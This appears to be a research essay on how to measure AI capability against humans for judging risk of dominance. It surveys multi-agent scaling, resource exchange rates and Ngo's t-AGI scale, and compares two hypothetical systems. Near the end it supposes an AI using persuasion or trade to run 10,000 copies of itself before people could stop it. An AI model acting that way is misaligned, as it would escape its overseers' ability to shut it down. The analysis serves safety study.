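Whether AI agents perform better in teams than alone depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams performed 80.8% better than single agents on financial reasoning that the team could divide up, but 70.0% worse on planning in which each step depended on the last.

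Copies that work on the same question also tend to give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrow a formula from survey statistics to allow for this:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent ones and a million are worth 10. In experiments with small open models, 30 agents debating hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety of answers than one agent did. Mixing different models helped, but changing how the agents communicated didn't. Copies also agree when they are all correct, so agreement isn't always a fault. The formula doesn't cover copies that each do a different part of a job.

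*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of teamwork by training a model to act as a small company. A chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, all of them copies of the same model. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the company scored 39.0% and a single copy scored 23.8%. Across a range of tests, a single copy that could write as much as the whole company recovered about four-fifths of the company's advantage, but took about three times as long. Most of the gain therefore came from more thinking, and the extra copies mainly saved time.

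### What ability is worth in resources

An AI system may start with less money, fewer computers and fewer allies than the people it faces, so the measure has to capture how much of each resource a given lead in ability can replace.

Chess players find an exchange rate between skill and material by removing the stronger player's pieces until the games come out even. Researchers could do the same in a simulated economy. If an AI system breaks even against a team that starts with five times as much money, its extra skill is worth a fivefold difference in starting money in that simulation. Repeating the test with computers, staff or time would give a rate for each resource. The rates would probably change with the strength of the players, as the value of a knight does in chess.

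A measure would also have to capture how many weaker agents it takes to match one stronger agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares using a fixed amount of computing power for one stronger agent with using it for many agents in parallel. The better choice depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with more computing power, which varies from task to task.

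### Room to improve

AI now forecasts as well as the best humans, but whether it can get far ahead depends on how much more accurate forecasts can become. A measure would have to capture this room for improvement as well as the current gap between AI and humans.

Chojecki accounts for headroom in one part of his scale, the coordination score. He divides the improvement from adding agents by the gap between a single agent's score and a perfect 1. A team that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 gets 0.5 because it has closed half the gap, and so does a team that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95.

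This works only if the best possible score is known. It is known for an exam, but nobody knows how accurate the best possible election forecast would be. Researchers could estimate it by looking for a level at which many different systems stop improving, though those systems might share a weakness that a later one overcomes.

### A scale that continues above humans

Finally, the measure has to remain meaningful for abilities beyond those of the best human, where IQ and standard deviations of human skill stop being meaningful. Romero and colleagues tie each level of the 18 scales that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use to rate tasks to the share of the world's people who could succeed. With a base of 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

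The size of a level differed greatly between abilities. For the volume of a task, each extra level made success about 32 times as rare. For knowledge, the figure was about 5, and for comprehension it was about 1, so tasks rated as harder were barely harder. An AI system at level 4 on every scale would therefore be further ahead of people in some abilities than in others.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how one would perform. The models adjusted results from school exams and short reasoning tests, none of which covered anything like negotiating a treaty. On one set of reasoning puzzles, the models predicted a whole sample's success rates from a subgroup's rates to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. On international school tests in mathematics and science, their predictions were less accurate than the subgroup's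 unadjusted rates.

With a base of 10, even this scale runs out of people just below level 10, because the world has only about 8 billion. A system at level 12 would match one person in a trillion, or the best person from about 125 Earths.

Genewein and colleagues suggest tests that need no human scores. AI systems could write the questions that best distinguish between other AI systems, or evaluators could measure how far a system can compress data, which requires finding the patterns in it. These tests might rank systems far more capable than us, but they wouldn't show how many people could match such a system. Economic productivity is a closer measure of power, but it depends on the owner's money and equipment as well as the system's ability.

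### Beating *n* experts in time *t*

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that specifies how many people an AI is compared with and how long they have to work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he classifies AI systems by a length of time, *t*. To count as a *t*-AGI, a system must do better at most kinds of intellectual work than the majority of experts would if they had that long for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would have to found a start-up. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI could do basically everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into parts.

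A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI. Eight billion people would do 8 billion years of work in that year, 40,000 times as much as 20,000 experts would do in the ten years that Genewein and colleagues allow.

The result is a boundary instead of a single number. A system might beat any thousand people who have an hour but lose to ten people who have a month. This would be useful to know, because an attack on a computer network may be over in an hour while a campaign for office takes years. But Ngo doesn't specify the people's tools or the date, and his tasks aren't contests in which the people try to stop the AI.

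He also leaves out how many copies of the AI are running. He suggests measuring the fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs, but expects this to be negligible in almost every case, because the main difficulty is being able to do the task at all. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Even that many agents presumably used only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

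One commenter objected that experts do much of their work before a timed test begins. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has studied the subject for decades. Ngo replied that testing an AI on the questions an expert has been studying would be unfair, and that the proper comparison is a month of new research for both. The commenter answered that people who want to make money, do science or take over the world can choose which areas to explore. A competitor for dominance will also choose areas that suit it, so a test could let each side choose half the tasks.

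#### Collecting the data

Researchers could afford to test only a small part of Ngo's scale. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, one attempt at one task by a thousand experts working for a year would cost $200 million. By the time they finished, the AI system they were being compared with would be long out of date. Genewein and colleagues call benchmarks based on large organisations completely impractical for similar reasons. Researchers would have to test small groups over short periods and extrapolate to larger groups and longer periods.

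Forecasting has the most data so far, because researchers already compare AI with groups of experts, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. But Metaculus combines its experts' separate answers, whereas Ngo's groups work together. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute could run small team contests in software and security. AI companies could compare a model with hundreds of their own staff on real projects, but they have an interest in the result.

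Money is one limit, and the supply of skilled question writers is another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that very few people have the expertise, judgement and knowledge of AI's failures to write the hardest test questions. Ten thousand less expert people can't replace a hundred of them, because they would mostly write questions that the best models already answer easily.

### Margins over groups of experts

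Chojecki's test for superintelligence compares AI directly with groups of experts who work under the same limits on cost and equipment. He sorts tasks into families, such as programming or research, and calculates a margin for each:

margin = average lead over the experts / standard error of that lead

The standard error is the spread of the leads on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A system passes in a family if its margin is at least 2, and it must pass in at least 95% of families. It must also meet separate requirements for coordination, cost and continued self-improvement.

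The margin grows with the number of tasks, which is a problem. Suppose an AI system leads the experts by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leads have a spread of 0.1.

| Tasks in the family | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 4 |

The system fails with 25 tasks and passes easily with 400, though its lead is the same. The margin shows how confident we can be that there is a lead, not how large the lead is. A better measure of size would divide the lead by the spread itself, which gives 0.2 in every row. Even then, quality scores can't exceed 1, so if the experts score 0.95, no AI can lead by more than 0.05.

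Collecting the data would be expensive, but a government or a large company could pay for it. For 20 families of 100 tasks each, with a team of five experts spending one day on every task, the human data would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 years of labour. So far, Chojecki has illustrated the scale only with synthetic experiments.

The table sets the three proposals against the seven requirements.

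| Requirement | Romero and colleagues | Ngo | Chojecki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting opponents | No | No | No |
| Stated human side | World population | Size and time, but not tools or date | Expert groups under the same limits as the AI |
| Weights for power | No | No | Weights, but not based on power |
| Copies and speed | No | Left out | Partly |
| Exchange rate with resources | No | Share of the world's computing | Cost only |
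| Headroom | No | No | Only for coordination |
| Meaning above humans | As rarity | Up to 8 billion people | No, because scores stop at 1 |

### Two systems in opposite orders

A measure with good data on all seven requirements would still have to combine them. For example, it might have to compare two hypothetical systems. System A is as good as a top expert and runs as a million copies, each ten times as fast as a person. System B is a single copy that works at human speed but is far better than anyone alive.

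| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Speed compared with a person | 10 times | 1 time |
| Individual ability, in standard deviations above the median professional | 5 | 15 |
| Value of an hour's work at human speed, in top-expert hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total labour, in top experts | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

B has greater individual ability, but A's total labour is 10,000 times B's. The labour score assumes that a million copies do a million times as much work as one. If the exponent for parallel work is 0.3, they do only about 63 times as much. A's total then falls to about 630, even with its extra speed, which puts B ahead on both scores.

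Which system is closer to dominance depends partly on whether winning requires an idea that no top expert could have. Suppose an expert has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a decisive invention in a day's work. A's copies do 10 million days of expert work every day, so they would need about 100 days on average to find it if their attempts were independent. If an expert has no chance of finding it, A never will, but B might within a week.

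It also matters whether B can get more computers. With 10,000 copies that worked together perfectly, it would match A's total labour and keep its lead in ability. If people discovered B early, they might be able to stop it by switching off one set of machines, whereas A could be running for thousands of customers who depend on it. But if A is on sale, governments can run a million copies too, so A's numbers give it no advantage over them. There might be no system as capable as B for them to use. A's copies are also dangerous as a group only if they pursue the same aim.

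A is closer to dominance if people can keep B to one copy and there is no decisive idea for B to find, but B is closer if it could use persuasion or trade to get 10,000 copies of itself running before anybody stopped it. We can't tell from their scores which case holds.

### One number or a profile?

The comparison is a good argument for a profile, meaning a separate figure for each ability and resource. Combining these figures into a single number requires weights, and the weights determine whether A or B ranks first. Majumdar proves that if evaluators may choose any weights, the only score a system is guaranteed is its score on its worst task. Both A and B would do badly by that standard, since A can't come up with B's ideas and B can't answer a million letters in a day.

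Small changes in the weights can matter too. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at no more than 5% of tasks. Majumdar shows that moving slightly more than 5% of the total weight onto one task the system fails is enough to disqualify it, however well it does at everything else.

But ability profiles rarely give a clear ranking. If two systems had 18 unrelated abilities and were equally likely to lead on each, the chance that either would lead on all 18 is about one in 131,000. Real models' abilities are correlated, which makes this much more likely, but close rivals usually have different strengths. Anyone deciding which system to restrict still needs a way to weigh those strengths against each other.

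One number is also more useful for forecasting than a profile of separate abilities. Each ability would need its own trend, based on fewer results, and a benchmark may become too easy before the trend is clear. Combining benchmarks makes the trend less noisy, and Genewein and colleagues recommend doing so to extrapolate AI progress. Since one number captures most of the variation in models' benchmark scores, forecasters would lose fairly little by using it to estimate when one copy of a model will match a top expert. They would need a separate forecast of computing power to estimate how many copies could run.

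That is a sensible use for a single number, but the number predicts when a system like A could exist, not what would happen if people had to compete with it. Researchers could test whether a profile predicts the outcome of such competition better. Before a series of contests between AI systems and human teams, they could publish one set of predictions based on the single score and another based on the profile, then compare both with the results.
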